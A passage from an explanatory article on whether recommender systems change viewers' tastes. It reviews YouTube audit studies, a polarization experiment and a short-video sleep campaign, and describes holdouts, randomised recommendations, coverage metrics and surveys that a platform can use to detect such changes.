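In a second experiment, accounts played 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a moderate person's history. After about 30 of these, the sidebar looked like a moderate viewer's and the homepage was neutral on average, but the homepage still offered a few far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

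This is good evidence that YouTube wasn't pushing such viewers towards more partisan videos than they were choosing anyway. It doesn't contradict Chaney and colleagues' simulation, because pulling unusual viewers towards the mainstream could make people's viewing more alike, though the study didn't measure whether it did.

The method can't detect a change in taste because it uses bots, which have no tastes. The real histories may also reflect years of earlier recommendations, whose effects the comparison would count as the person's own preference. The experiments ran in early 2023, after YouTube's 2019 changes to reduce recommendations of harmful content, so they provide little evidence about earlier versions. They also used only desktop histories, gave every video on a channel the same political score and compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

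*Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) examines whether browsing other websites also influences YouTube's homepage recommendations. Its bots visit news articles on those sites before collecting the recommendations. Bots that only watch videos would miss any effect of this browsing.

### What happened when real people watched

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations change people's opinions, using four experiments with 8,883 participants on a site that resembled YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each one after the first from four recommendations. Some participants saw two recommendations that took the same side as the last video and two that took the other side. The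 rest saw three that took the same side.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. But people's opinions barely moved. On a scale from 0 to 1, the only clear effects were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, both in the same experiment. The first three experiments were large enough to reliably detect average effects of about 0.02 to 0.04.

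In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Which sequence they watched made no detectable difference to their opinions. Assigning moderates to liberal or conservative videos did have a modest effect on their opinions, so the experiment could detect some persuasion.

The average session lasted 23 minutes, and the surveys followed immediately. Liu and colleagues stress that their experiment can't rule out effects from months of viewing or on a small, vulnerable group. Its recommendations also ignored people's viewing histories, and the set of videos was fixed, so creators couldn't respond. They report that a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with over 2,000 frequent YouTube users increased consumption of balanced news but also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

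Opinions about gun control are probably much harder to change than an interest in bicycle repair. The results are strong evidence against claims that YouTube rapidly radicalises large numbers of people, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't slowly change everyday tastes.

### A campaign that retrained the recommender

The clearest evidence of a feedback loop on a live service comes from another short-video platform. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign to stop people watching late at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to sleep, but only for a randomly chosen group of users.

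Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use rose by 2.18%. Usage stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, so it had little data on how much those users would like them and kept showing too few. The campaign broke this cycle when people responded well and the recommender began to show them more celebrity content. As evidence, the researchers traced how the videos people saw changed after the campaign and compared users who had seen different amounts of celebrity content before it.

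Random assignment makes the increase convincing, but the explanation is less certain. The campaign may also have given people a new taste for celebrity videos, which would look similar in the log. Either way, a test that measured only whether people watched the reminders would have missed the lasting increase in use.

### How a platform can watch for these changes

A team can also use a *long-term holdout*, the group it keeps on the old recommender after a launch, to test whether tastes have changed. At the end of the holdout, the team shows this group and a matching group on the new recommender the same randomly chosen videos, so a difference in their responses can't come from seeing different videos in the test. If one group finishes 12% of the cycling videos and the other 13%, the team needs about 17,000 independent impressions per group to detect the gap reliably. In practice it needs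 more, because each person supplies several impressions, which aren't independent of each other.

The team should also check which users have left. If the new recommender drove away people who dislike cycling, the remaining users will appear more interested in it on average, even if nobody's taste has changed. Comparing people who had similar tastes at the start helps to separate the effect of users leaving from real changes in taste.

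A continuous stream of randomised recommendations can reveal changes sooner. If the gap between recommended and random videos were as large as in KuaiRand, filling one in 200 recommendation slots at random would lower the average share of a video watched by only about 0.1 percentage points. A platform can also randomise exposure to whole categories. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix experiment with eight groups of about a million users, in which each group saw more titles of one kind, such as films or unscripted shows. Extra exposure can affect later recommendations, as it did in the sleep campaign, so the team should mark the randomised rows in the log and keep them out of training when it needs a measurement without that effect.

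*Catalogue coverage* measures how widely the platform spreads its recommendations, for example by counting the videos that make up 95% of impressions. Coverage across the platform can be high even if each person watches only one subject, so the team should also calculate it for individual viewers. Counting how many creators in each subject are still uploading after six months gives an early sign of changes in supply.

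*User surveys* can show whether people are glad about how their viewing has changed, which watch time can't. People whose tastes have changed may approve of the result for that reason, so it helps to ask new users what they want and compare their later viewing with those answers. Surveys should include people who have stopped using the service. Keeping in touch with participants is difficult. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested changes to the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit over several months. Of the 17,095 people who installed its browser extension in the summer of 2024, 5,294 still had it the following January.

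Together, these measurements can help the team find the cause of a change:

| What the team observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both groups respond differently to random videos than they did a year ago | Ordinary drift, or an effect that has reached both groups |
| Only the new recommender's users respond differently, and the same kinds of people have stayed | The recommender has changed their tastes |
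| Responses to random videos are stable, but coverage is falling | The recommender is collecting data on fewer videos |
| Uploads on a subject are falling although people still respond well to it | Creators are losing their audience |

A viewer holdout can't confirm the last explanation, because both groups share the same creators. The team could instead launch the new recommender in some countries first and compare uploads there with uploads elsewhere. This works best where creators and viewers share a language that few people in the other countries speak.
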